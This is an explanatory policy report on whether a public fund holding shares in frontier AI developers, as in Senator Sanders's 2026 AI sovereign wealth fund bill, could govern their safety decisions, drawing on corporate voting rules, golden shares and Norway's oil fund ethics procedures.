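# Using public ownership stakes to govern the safety conduct of frontier AI developers

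## What a share in an AI company lets its owner decide

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. These companies are owned by founders, employees, investors and, in OpenAI's case, a charity. In 2026 American politicians began to debate whether the public should own part of them too. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would put half the stock of the largest AI firms into a public fund, meaning an investment fund that a state owns for its citizens. Three days later President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes of its own (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

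Much of the argument has been about money, but Sanders's bill would also give the public votes and board seats. This raises the separate question of whether a state could use its shares to decide how carefully these companies train, test and release their models. The answer depends on who makes those decisions now and what a share entitles its owner to do.

### Who takes the safety decisions

A developer's safety conduct means its decisions about training, testing, securing, releasing, withholding or pausing its models. OpenAI has published enough about its procedures for an outsider to follow a model through most of these decisions.

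A model acquires its abilities during a long computation called a training run. Research managers plan the runs, and senior executives commit the money and the computers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use.

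Safety teams then test the model, sometimes with help from outside evaluators who run their own tests or review the developer's claims. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. For all but manipulation, it defines three tiers of capability. A model in the top cyber tier could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Test scores alone do not determine a model's tier. OpenAI calls the decision "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so anyone who wants to govern safety through ownership needs influence over the person who makes it.

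Security staff control access to the model's weights, the trained parameters that in effect are the model. Employees may start using a model well before the public does, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this internal use as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. The company then decides whether to release the model. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added safeguards. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations. Under the April 2025 version of the company's older Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board may reverse it. After release, a company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run.

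A developer can pause work at any point. In August 2026 OpenAI paused a major training run. It gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Executives made that decision, but staff handle smaller pauses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising and expects its safety, security and research teams to stop the activity if a serious violation looks likely.

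Shareholders appear nowhere in this sequence.

### Profits, votes and what a majority cannot order

A share combines two kinds of rights. Profit rights entitle its owner to dividends and a portion of the proceeds if someone buys the company. Control rights include voting, appointing directors and vetoing decisions. In the simplest company, every share carries the same amount of both, but founders and investors can agree to separate them, and at AI companies they usually have.

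Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* values a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. A government that held such a stake without votes would have a large financial interest in the company's growth but no say over how it grew.

Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors. American companies usually hold a separate vote for each seat, so an owner with 51% of the votes can fill every seat and leave an owner with 49% with none. An investor with 5% gets a seat only if the company agrees to it by contract or enough other shareholders back its candidate.

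Shareholders elect the board but do not run the company. Delaware's corporation statute, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI, puts the board in charge of managing the business, and the board leaves daily operations to executives. Shareholders also vote on mergers and charter changes, though the board must normally propose these first. On most other matters, they can pass resolutions urging a course of action, but the directors may decline to follow them.

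In the 1906 English case *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate v Cuninghame*, holders of about 55% of the votes resolved that the company should sell its business. The directors thought the sale unwise and refused, and the Court of Appeal sided with them. The company's founding rules had given management to the directors, and a simple majority could not override them on individual decisions. The practical reasons for this arrangement are that directors have the information and the time, shareholders come and go, and a majority that could issue orders might run the company for its own purposes at the minority's expense.

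A majority owner who wants a dangerous model withheld cannot order this directly, but can elect directors who share that view. Those directors can order it or dismiss a chief executive who resists. The majority owner of a Delaware company can usually remove directors at any time without giving a reason, unless the company staggers their terms over several years. The threat of removal will often be enough to make the board act.

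Elected directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and all its shareholders. A director whom a public fund nominated therefore could not just follow the fund's instructions. A controlling shareholder has obligations too, and Delaware courts closely examine transactions that give it a benefit the other shareholders do not receive. But these courts seldom second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest. A board that postponed a release because it thought the model was dangerous would therefore face little risk from a shareholder's lawsuit.

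Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the company that runs OpenAI's business, are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must consider more than shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, states that its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated public benefit, which is the responsible development of advanced AI. Delaware law does not specify how much weight each should get. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance them, and they need 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth in a listed company. A public fund with quite a small stake would therefore gain a right to sue that ordinary citizens lack, although the courts' deference to directors would make such a suit hard to win.

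### Unequal votes and golden shares

Many technology companies sell the public shares with one vote each while their founders keep shares with ten or twenty. Fortune (2026) named Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta as examples in February, when SpaceX was considering the same design. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Across all industries the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Big investors have long objected to unequal votes but keep buying, perhaps because of the returns. Since 1980, according to Ritter's figures, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks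 by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

If a founder owns a fraction *f* of a company in shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder has *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*) of the votes. This is a majority when *f* exceeds 1/(*k* + 1), so a founder needs a little over 9% of the company with ten-vote shares, or 5% with twenty-vote shares.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 20 with ten votes each, and the other 80 carry one vote each, so the founder has 200 of the 280 votes. A new law then makes the company issue 100 one-vote shares to a public fund. The fund would own half the company but have only 100 of the 380 votes, about 26%, while the founder would still have 53%. The state would collect half the profits but lose every vote on which the founder opposed it.

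If the law instead took half of every holder's existing shares with their votes intact, the fund would have exactly 50% of the votes, enough for a deadlock but not for control. But many charters convert ten-vote shares into ordinary ones when they change hands, and under such a charter the fund would be back at 26%. The fund's control therefore depends more on how the law is drafted than on the percentage of shares it takes.

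A golden share, by contrast, carries vetoes over listed decisions, whatever its economic value. The British government kept golden shares in companies it privatised in the 1980s, mainly to block takeovers. The US government took one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel. That share includes a veto over moving the headquarters, among other things. A state with a golden share in an AI developer could stop a release if releases were on the list, but it could not use the veto to make the company run a test or fund a safety team.

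### What a public fund can hold

Public funds, also called sovereign wealth funds or public wealth funds, differ widely in how much control they seek. Norway's fund holds small stakes in thousands of listed companies and is not allowed to own more than 10% of the voting shares of any of them. Singapore's Temasek, by contrast, owns more than half of Singapore Airlines.

A state's stake in a company can range from a passive holding to outright control. The state can hold non-voting shares, or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. It can hold voting shares and promise not to use them freely. When the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed, with limited exceptions, to vote as Intel's board recommends. A state can also add a golden share to a small holding, or take a controlling stake, which lets it choose most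 directors or decide most votes. A controlling stake need not be a majority, since 30% or 40% may be enough when the other shares are scattered among thousands of owners, many of whom never vote. Finally, a state can own the whole company.

The United States has already moved partway along this range without a formal fund. Lichtenberg reported in June that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates the Trump administration holds equity, warrants or golden shares in roughly 20 private companies.

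### Who can outvote whom today

How far a given stake would reach depends on who already has the votes.

| Developer | Kind of control | Who chooses the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Founder | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes |
| Meta | Founder | Mark Zuckerberg, through ten-vote shares |
| Alphabet (Google) | Founders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together, through ten-vote shares |
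| OpenAI Group | Foundation | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director |
| Anthropic | Trust and founders | A trust elects the majority; the founders' share has 50.1% of the vote on the rest |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Widely held | Dispersed shareholders, none near a majority |

Musk has the strongest position. Before SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI, listed in June, he held 85.1% of its votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Critics who wrote to SpaceX before the listing said he controlled 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. They pointed out that only a vote of the shares he controls can remove him, Fortune (2026) reported in May. SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A* that he would be able to decide matters that need shareholders' approval.

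The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, has the votes to replace OpenAI's directors at any time, although it owns only 26% of the company's equity, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Those figures date from October 2025. OpenAI has since filed for a stock-market listing, but the filing was confidential, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

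Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, belongs in two categories. Its trust picks most directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The founders' 50.1% cannot be diluted, so a public fund could not gain a majority through new ordinary shares, however many were issued, unless the law that created the fund overrode Anthropic's charter.

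Microsoft and Amazon are the only companies in the table where an investor could gain control by buying ordinary shares on the market. To control any of the others, a public fund would need the current controller's consent or a statute.

### Four positions

Advocates of public control want a public fund to take controlling stakes and use its votes and board seats to set safety conduct, because the people who now decide on releases answer to founders and investors. Others prefer regulation without ownership, because laws, inspections and penalties can bind every developer, and a state with no shares has no profits to protect. A third group wants a small or non-voting public stake so that citizens share in the gains, and would leave safety to other institutions. Supporters of full public operation think a company with any private shareholders would still face commercial pressure, so they want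 the state to run the most capable systems itself.

Disagreements about public ownership stakes are partly about power, including whether an owner can order anything that a regulator cannot, and whether foundations and trusts that already hold such powers have managed to use them against investors. They are also about competence, including whether any owner can tell if a model is safe, and whether state-owned companies have a better safety record than private ones. Other questions are who would cast the state's votes and answer for them, and what a fund could do about developers it does not own, including foreign ones. An owner with the power to block dangerous releases can also block ones it merely dislikes. David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, objected that public ownership would fuse companies with the government and could end in political control over citizens.

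## How Norway's fund excludes companies, and why exclusion is not control

Norway has run its Government Pension Fund Global under ethical rules for more than twenty years. The fund invests the state's petroleum revenues abroad and was worth $2.2 trillion in May 2026, more than any other fund of its kind. The Reuters correspondent Fouche wrote that its rules had made it a global benchmark for ethical investing. A public fund with shares in AI developers could copy those rules. They would help it avoid owning companies that behave badly, but would give it little influence over how any company behaves.

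### From criteria to exclusion

Until November 2025 the fund followed guidelines from 2014 that contained two sets of criteria. The product criteria covered what a company makes. The fund could not invest in producers of tobacco, recreational cannabis or weapons whose normal use violates humanitarian principles, such as nuclear weapons and cluster munitions. It could also exclude miners and power producers that relied heavily on thermal coal, for instance those that earned at least 30% of their income from it.

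The conduct criteria covered serious human rights violations, abuses in war, severe environmental damage, unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions, gross corruption and "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms". A company could be excluded if there was an unacceptable risk that it would cause or contribute to such a violation. Exclusion under these criteria was optional, whereas for cigarette makers it was compulsory. None of the criteria mentions AI, so a case against a developer that released a dangerous model would have to rest on human rights or the catch-all category.

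An advisory body, the Council on Ethics, looks for companies that meet the criteria. The finance ministry appoints its five members from the central bank's nominations, and nine staff support them. The Council uses two news-monitoring services, reports from campaign groups and its own investigations. It must hear the company's side early and, in conduct cases, had to send the company a draft before making a recommendation. In 2025 it worked on 363 companies and recommended excluding 17, according to the Council's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

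The central bank, Norges Bank, manages the fund and made the final decision. Before excluding a company for its conduct, the bank had to consider whether it could achieve more as a shareholder, by talking to management and voting. In May 2025 it chose this course for the mining companies Rio Tinto and South32, partners in a plan to expand a bauxite mine in the Amazon rainforest, although the Council had recommended excluding both.

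The bank could also place a company under observation when the evidence or the outlook was uncertain. It did so with Toronto-Dominion Bank, which American authorities had fined $3 billion in 2024 for failures in its money-laundering controls. The Council thought the fines gave Toronto-Dominion a reason to improve, so the owner was relying on regulators to change the company's behaviour.

Norges Bank published each decision, and the Council published its reasoning at the same time. At the end of 2025 the fund was excluding 180 companies, 115 on the Council's advice and 65 on the bank's own initiative because of coal. Another 20 were under observation.

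Norway's fund owns 1.5% of the average listed company, according to Hiru News, well below its 10% cap on voting shares.

### Caterpillar and the suspension

The case of Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery, went through the whole procedure in 2025. At the end of 2024 the fund owned 1.23% of the company, worth NOK 24.4 billion, or about $2.1 billion. The Council found that Israeli authorities were using Caterpillar's bulldozers for widespread unlawful destruction of Palestinian property, and that the company had done nothing to prevent it. Deliveries to Israel were about to resume, so the Council judged the risk of further violations unacceptable. It recommended exclusion on 2 July, Norges Bank agreed, and both bodies published their decisions on 25 August. The fund's shares and their votes passed to other investors.

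The American government publicly expressed concern about the fund's sale of its Caterpillar shares. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, was more worried that it would become a "template" for selling technology shares worth as much as $230 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). The Council planned to look at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which a United Nations rapporteur had accused of giving Israel cloud and AI services for surveillance. The seven biggest American technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's shareholdings, and the fund pays for about a quarter of Norway's annual budget, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025).

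On 4 November parliament voted 85 to 17 to change the rules, with the governing Labour Party opposing its usual allies (Bloomberg, *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments*, 2025). Three days later the ministry repealed the 2014 guidelines. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) keep the old criteria but allow no new exclusions. The Council now passes its findings to Norges Bank without publishing them, and the bank uses them in its dealings with companies. The bank can still lift existing exclusions but cannot add any, so the total of 180 cannot have risen since.

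Cecilie Hellestveit, a lawyer who resigned from the Council in protest, disputes that the technology holdings were ever in danger. She said that the decision "had no root in reality", according to Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025). The old rules partly support her, because Norges Bank could always keep the shares and engage with the company, as it did with Rio Tinto. But the bank followed the Council's advice in 13 of the 15 cases published in 2025, so Stoltenberg had some reason to expect that a recommendation against Microsoft would lead to a sale.

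In October 2026 a committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of the central bank, proposed permanent rules. Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company first, and would exclude it only if that failed. The Council would still assess the risk but would no longer recommend what to do about it. The fund could also buy shares in nuclear-weapons producers in allied nuclear states, and would keep publishing its exclusions and the reasons for them, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026).

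Tveitdal (2026) reported in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that the committee would also let economic considerations override ethical ones in some cases. Amnesty International objected that the changes would weaken independent control of the fund. Parliament will decide after a public consultation, and the interim rules apply until then.

The episode exposed a weakness that a fund concentrated in AI companies would share. Arild Hermstad, leader of Norway's Greens, complained that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want". Norway's fund owned shares in about 7,200 companies and still could not contemplate selling its largest holding. A fund that held half of each leading AI developer would depend far more on a few share prices, and every decision that lowered them would cost its owners money.

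### What selling does to a company

When a fund sells a company's shares on the stock market, the company loses no money, because another investor buys them. The sale can still hurt the company if it lowers the share price, since the company must then offer investors a higher return when it raises new capital. Economists call this return the cost of capital. If it rises far enough, some of the company's projects stop being worthwhile.

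The finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) calculated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that ethical investors raise the cost of capital of the companies they avoid by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. They estimated that less than 2% of American stock-market wealth follows ethical criteria, and assumed that these investors avoid about a quarter of companies. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business interview, *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, they said that the increase was only 8 basis points even when they used a trade group's much higher estimate of ethical investing.

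A simplified calculation shows why the effect is so small. Let *θ* be the proportion of wealth that belongs to ethical investors, *q* the proportion of the market they avoid, *ρ* the correlation between the returns of the avoided shares and the rest, and *P* the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets. If the two groups of shares are equally volatile, the avoided shares must offer an additional return of roughly

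2*P*(1 − *ρ*) × *q* × *θ* / (1 − *θ*).

With illustrative values of 6% for *P*, 0.93 for *ρ*, 25% for *q* and 2% for *θ*, the additional return is 0.43 basis points. Because *ρ* is close to 1, the two groups of shares are near substitutes, and other investors need only a slightly higher return to buy what the ethical ones sell. With the other values unchanged, the additional return reaches one percentage point only when *θ* is about 83%. Berk and van Binsbergen likewise concluded that ethical investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices changed little when companies entered or left a widely used ethical index.

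The result depends on the avoided shares having close substitutes. That assumption is safe for a quarter of the stock market but weaker for the few frontier AI companies, so selling their shares might move prices more. However, investors have been eager to finance AI, and Berk and van Binsbergen argue that when one investor refuses to fund a profitable project, others fund it instead.

Exclusion may also influence companies through publicity. The Council on Ethics reports that some companies it contacted made changes to avoid exclusion. American officials objected to the sale of a 1.23% stake in Caterpillar, which suggests that they cared more about the published reasons than the money. For a company that cares about its reputation, the threat of exclusion may matter more than the sale. Once the fund sells, though, it can no longer use that threat and has no votes in the company.

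### Selling compared with voting

Voting looks much better in theory. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models companies that can either pollute, causing harm *h*, or pay a cost *d* to become clean. Each shareholder gives some weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, to other people's welfare. Shareholders with small stakes in many companies lose almost nothing when one company cleans up, so they vote for it whenever *h* is greater than *d*, even if *λ* is tiny.

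Suppose a cleanup costs a company $100 million and prevents $300 million of harm. An investor who owns a hundred-thousandth of the company loses $1,000. If she gives other people's welfare a weight of only 1%, she values the net social gain of $200 million at $2 million, so she would favor the cleanup. Broccardo and colleagues conclude that voting produces the best outcome for society if a majority of investors are even slightly altruistic. Selling does so only if all investors are significantly altruistic, because selfish investors buy the shares that others sell. When most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, though neither usually produces the best outcome.

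The model behind the case for voting makes three assumptions that fit AI developers badly. It gives shareholders a binding vote on the decision itself, but American shareholders can usually only advise the board on such matters. It assumes that ownership is widely spread, but founders control Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX. It also assumes that everyone knows how large the harm is, but disputes over AI releases are often about the size of the harm.

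A public fund that owned half of a developer would also bear half the cost of any delay. If postponing a release cost the company $2 billion and prevented $5 billion of expected harm to the public, a fund that considered only its own returns would vote against the delay, because its share of the cost would be $1 billion. It would vote for the delay only if its managers also had to count the harm to citizens.

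The fund's votes at technology companies show how little a small shareholder's vote can do. In 2023 the fund published its view on responsible AI, which asks boards to take responsibility for how their companies use AI, to manage the risks and to be open about their systems. At Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025, it voted for a shareholder proposal requesting a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems, and against reappointing Satya Nadella as chair. The proposal failed and Nadella was reappointed. Neither vote concerned how Microsoft trains or releases its models.

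Fund officials have complained to Hiru News that unequal classes of shares erode the rights of independent investors. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment mandate government pension fund global* allows the fund to lend out its shares but requires it to keep at least one voting share in each company for every general meeting. One share lets the fund express an opinion but has no effect on the result.

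### What control of an AI developer would take

To decide a developer's safety conduct, a fund would need far more votes than Norway allows its fund to hold. Outside the fund, the Norwegian state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but it leaves safety there to a separate regulator.

A fund with control would also need a duty to use its votes. The Norwegian government has told parliament that its pension fund "is not a policy tool" for anything except long-term saving, and that investment decisions are independent of the ministry. The ethical rules limit that saving by identifying companies that Norway should not profit from, and even then the conduct criteria leave the managers wide discretion. A fund with control would need a law that made safety one of its purposes and specified when it must act, for example when a developer is about to release a model that exceeds a stated risk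 threshold without adequate safeguards.

A fund would need technical staff to know when a developer had reached that point. The Council on Ethics has nine employees and a budget of NOK 20.3 million, about $2 million, to cover thousands of companies. It relies on public sources, consultants and what companies choose to reveal, and its report lists access to reliable, verifiable information as one of the two main difficulties in most human rights cases. These sources can be enough to establish that bulldozers demolished houses, because the results are visible. The evidence about an unreleased model is in the developer's internal test results and security reports, which an ordinary shareholder has no right to see. The fund would also need either directors or a contract that gave it access to this material.

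Timing is also a problem. The Norwegian criteria concern future risk, but the Council mostly infers that risk from what a company has already done. The fund put Toronto-Dominion under observation after the bank's American subsidiary had pleaded guilty to offences committed over ten years. Decisions are slow too. Norges Bank took eight weeks to act on the Caterpillar recommendation and six months on the one about Rio Tinto. A developer can finish testing a model and release it in less time, and if the weights are open, selling the shares afterwards will not undo the release. To influence the release, the fund would need directors on the developer's board who had seen the test results before the company decided.

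## The case for public control

Norway's fund can vote against a company's management or sell its shares. Advocates of public control in the United States want a fund with enough votes to overrule the people who run AI companies, and perhaps to replace them. The most detailed plan for such a fund is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026.

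### Why citizens should have votes

Sanders argued in his New York Times essay *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that a few billionaires are deciding, with almost no democratic input, how to build a technology that will change everyone's life. He also raised the fear that AI could come to act independently of people, with catastrophic results.

People who dislike a company's conduct can stop buying its products, but Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that markets add up the preferences of consumers, whereas public shares could add up the preferences of citizens about how to govern AI. Voters do not elect OpenAI's board, they point out, and have no ballot on whether a company should train its models for accuracy or to keep users engaged. Their point is strongest for people who are not customers, such as a patient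 whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack and who cannot protect herself by cancelling a subscription.

The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, similarly argues that no democratic body has the authority to set the principles that govern how AI systems behave. But he wants citizens to help write the documents that companies use to shape their models' conduct, and public institutions to interpret them. The democratic argument therefore supports public authority over AI without settling whether it should come through shares. Congress, also a democratic body, could regulate instead. Advocates of ownership need to show that an owner can do things a regulator cannot, or can act sooner.

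### Acting before the harm, from inside

The Act grew out of *Sharing the Algorithm*, an article by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025). They argue that owners see information directly and can act before a harm occurs, while regulators tend to react. A regulator has to describe forbidden conduct in advance, so a developer may be breaking no rule when its new model shows an ability that nobody foresaw. A director who sees the test results can argue for a delay the same day, without proving a violation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that giving the public a say in the boardroom could pause or delay some kinds of development, but they think current harms from AI are worse than that risk.

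Matt Bruenig (2026) of the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, describes the advantage of public ownership as "more fine-tuned control". His example is U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its golden share to keep an Illinois plant open. A general rule about steel plants would not have done that, and might have taken years to write. Wilkins and Tucker make the same comparison with a Biden-era climate fund, whose officials needed two years to commit its grants.

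The steel case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the government used a special veto there, not the votes of ordinary shares. It is also much easier to see whether a plant is open than whether a model is safe. Bruenig himself mentions that Trump shut down Anthropic's Fable model although the government owned none of the company. He uses this to show that private ownership does not protect companies from presidents, but it also shows that the state can act quickly without shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, that such orders are unpredictable and opaque, and that a stake created by statute would be steadier for companies and the public.

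### Sharing the gains

Advocates also want the people who bear the risks of AI to receive some of its profits. A private owner collects the gains from a risky release, while other people bear most of the harm. If the public owned half the company, the people exposed to the harm would also share in the gains, and their representatives would have reason to weigh the two against each other.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Wilkins and Tucker consider the money a fairly small part of the case. They warn that AI may be a bubble and that dividends at current valuations would probably total only tens of billions of dollars a year.

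The gap between those two figures creates a problem for control. Under the Act, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year. No payment may require the sale of shares, but the text does not forbid sales, and if dividends fell short, the money would have to come from sales or borrowing. Regular sales would dilute the fund's influence, although Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest otherwise. A fund that started with 50% of a company and sold a twentieth of its holding every year would have 47.5% after one year and about 30% after ten.

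### How 100 shares become 200

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or AI services. AI services means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The threshold would therefore cover chipmakers and robot manufacturers, but not a well-funded frontier developer with few customers, however capable its models were.

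A company would pay in newly issued shares. To give the fund half of the company, it would have to issue as many new shares as it already had outstanding, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100. An investor with ten of the original shares would keep all ten, but her stake would fall from 10% to 5%. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect owners to sue, arguing that this is an unconstitutional taking of property.

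The fund would receive new shares of every class in proportion to those already outstanding. This avoids the weakness of giving the public only one-vote shares. In the earlier example, the founder holds 20 ten-vote shares and others hold 80 one-vote shares. Under the Act, the company would issue the same number of each class to the fund, which would then have 280 of 560 votes. The founder's portion of the votes would drop from 71% to 36%.

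Later share issues would not reduce the fund's half, because a company would have to issue one share to the fund for every share it sold to investors or gave to employees. Some companies could give the fund outright control by mistake. If a company with 100 private shares and 100 fund shares bought back ten of the private ones, the fund would hold 100 of the remaining 190, a majority of 52.6%. A company that underpaid the tax would owe shares as if the rate were at least 60%, which means at least 150 new shares for every 100 original ones.

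Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission. Bruenig expects this to produce a new company around Google's Gemini models, half of which the fund would own. An AI company could not share directors with firms outside the industry, form joint ventures with them, or be "held by" an entity in another line of business. Read literally, that last condition could require Microsoft to give up its 27% of OpenAI. Separation would cut an AI developer off from the profits of a parent like Google, leaving it more dependent on its own sales and on outside investors.

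### Command or veto

The Act requires the fund's managers to place as many representatives on each board as the fund's shares entitle it to elect. Because the fund would hold exactly half the votes, that number would depend on which shareholders vote. The Act therefore does not guarantee the "equal representation on each company's board" that Sanders wrote the government would have.

With exactly half the votes, the fund could usually choose the whole board of a large listed company. Delaware companies normally elect directors by plurality, meaning that the candidate with the most votes wins each seat. The fund would always vote, but some private shareholders would not. If the fund held 100 of 200 shares and the holders of 90 private shares all voted against it, its candidates would still win every seat by 100 votes to 90.

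Elections at OpenAI and Anthropic would work differently, because the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust choose directors through special classes of stock and would certainly vote. The Act would apparently give the fund half of each class, so the vote would be tied if the fund disagreed with the other holder. Under Delaware law, directors stay in office until shareholders elect their successors, so a tie would keep the existing board in place. The fund would have the least power to change the board at the two developers that already have bodies meant to protect their missions.

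Other decisions need a majority of all outstanding votes, whether or not they are cast. The fund could block a merger or a change to the company's charter but could not pass either alone. It also could not remove a director between elections without the vote of at least one privately held share.

Suppose the fund and the private owners each had five of ten directors. A tied board cannot approve anything, so the fund's directors could block a budget, an acquisition or the appointment of a chief executive. But they might not be able to block the release of a model, because OpenAI's chief executive decides on releases unless the board reverses the decision, which five directors out of ten could not do. A motion to require board approval for future releases would fail by the same tie. The fund's directors could still bargain, for example by refusing to approve new financing until the company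 delayed a release. This would give them leverage, but it would be slower and cruder than having a director stop a dangerous model, as advocates envision.

In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026), a tax scholar who sympathizes with the idea, sees regulatory control as its main advantage. He therefore thinks the government needs a golden share or the kind of supervision that American states and the federal government imposed on public utilities. A golden share with a veto over releases would solve the problem of the tied board. The Act does not include one, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not envision a controlling stake in their original article.

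### Seven commissioners and five goals

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint its seven commissioners from lists submitted by Senate and House leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Whether these rules would keep the commission independent is disputed. Wilkins and Tucker admit that a bad government could misuse the shares, and want Congress to oversee the votes as it oversees regulators.

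The commission would have a chair, a vice-chair, and seats for labor, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. Sanders's official summary of the Act describes the AI commissioner as an expert in AI safety, but the bill requires only experience in "the development, deployment, or governance" of AI systems, so someone who had only marketed chatbots might qualify. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or have worked for one in the two years before appointment. The commission could hire staff with the fund's money, but no salary could exceed a federal pay level below $200,000 a year, far less than AI developers pay experienced researchers.

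The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives on company boards would have to advance the same goals, even when doing so conflicted with the financial interests of the company and its other shareholders. They could not be sued for this, although the scope of that immunity is a difficult legal question.

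This goes further than any rule governing Norway's fund. A director who postponed a profitable release for the sake of public safety would be doing what the law required. But the Act does not rank the goals, and they can conflict. Publishing the weights of a powerful model might help smaller competitors but endanger the public. A long safety delay might bankrupt a company that was running out of money and put its workers out of work. The Act also forbids using the fund's money to rescue an insolvent company, so the commission could not pay for a delay that a developer could not afford.

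In practice, the commissioners would set the ranking. The text doesn't specify a voting rule, but under a simple majority the AI and public-safety members would need two more votes. A director who hurried a release to save jobs would have the same legal protection as one who delayed it to prevent a cyberattack.

Citizens' payments would add pressure against delays. If a delay reduced the fund's value by 10%, from $7 trillion to $6.3 trillion, the yearly payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 a person. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) predicts that managers of such a fund would support chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. The law would instruct them to do otherwise, but it would also instruct them to keep the fund solvent. Congress could reduce the risk by ranking public safety first.

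### Safety powers in the text

The bill expressly empowers the commission to vote the shares, choose directors and manage the fund for its five goals. It does not mention testing a model, protecting its weights, delaying a release or pausing a training run. Advocates have to infer these powers, as well as access to information, from the board's general authority over the company. Directors of a Delaware company can normally inspect its records, so the fund's representatives could read safety tests, but the bill does not specify whether they may show them to the commission.

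The commission would have to publish a full record of its votes every quarter. Citizens might learn much less about what happened in the boardroom. The commission must report each year on the actions of "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, but taken literally this requirement covers nobody, because another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner.

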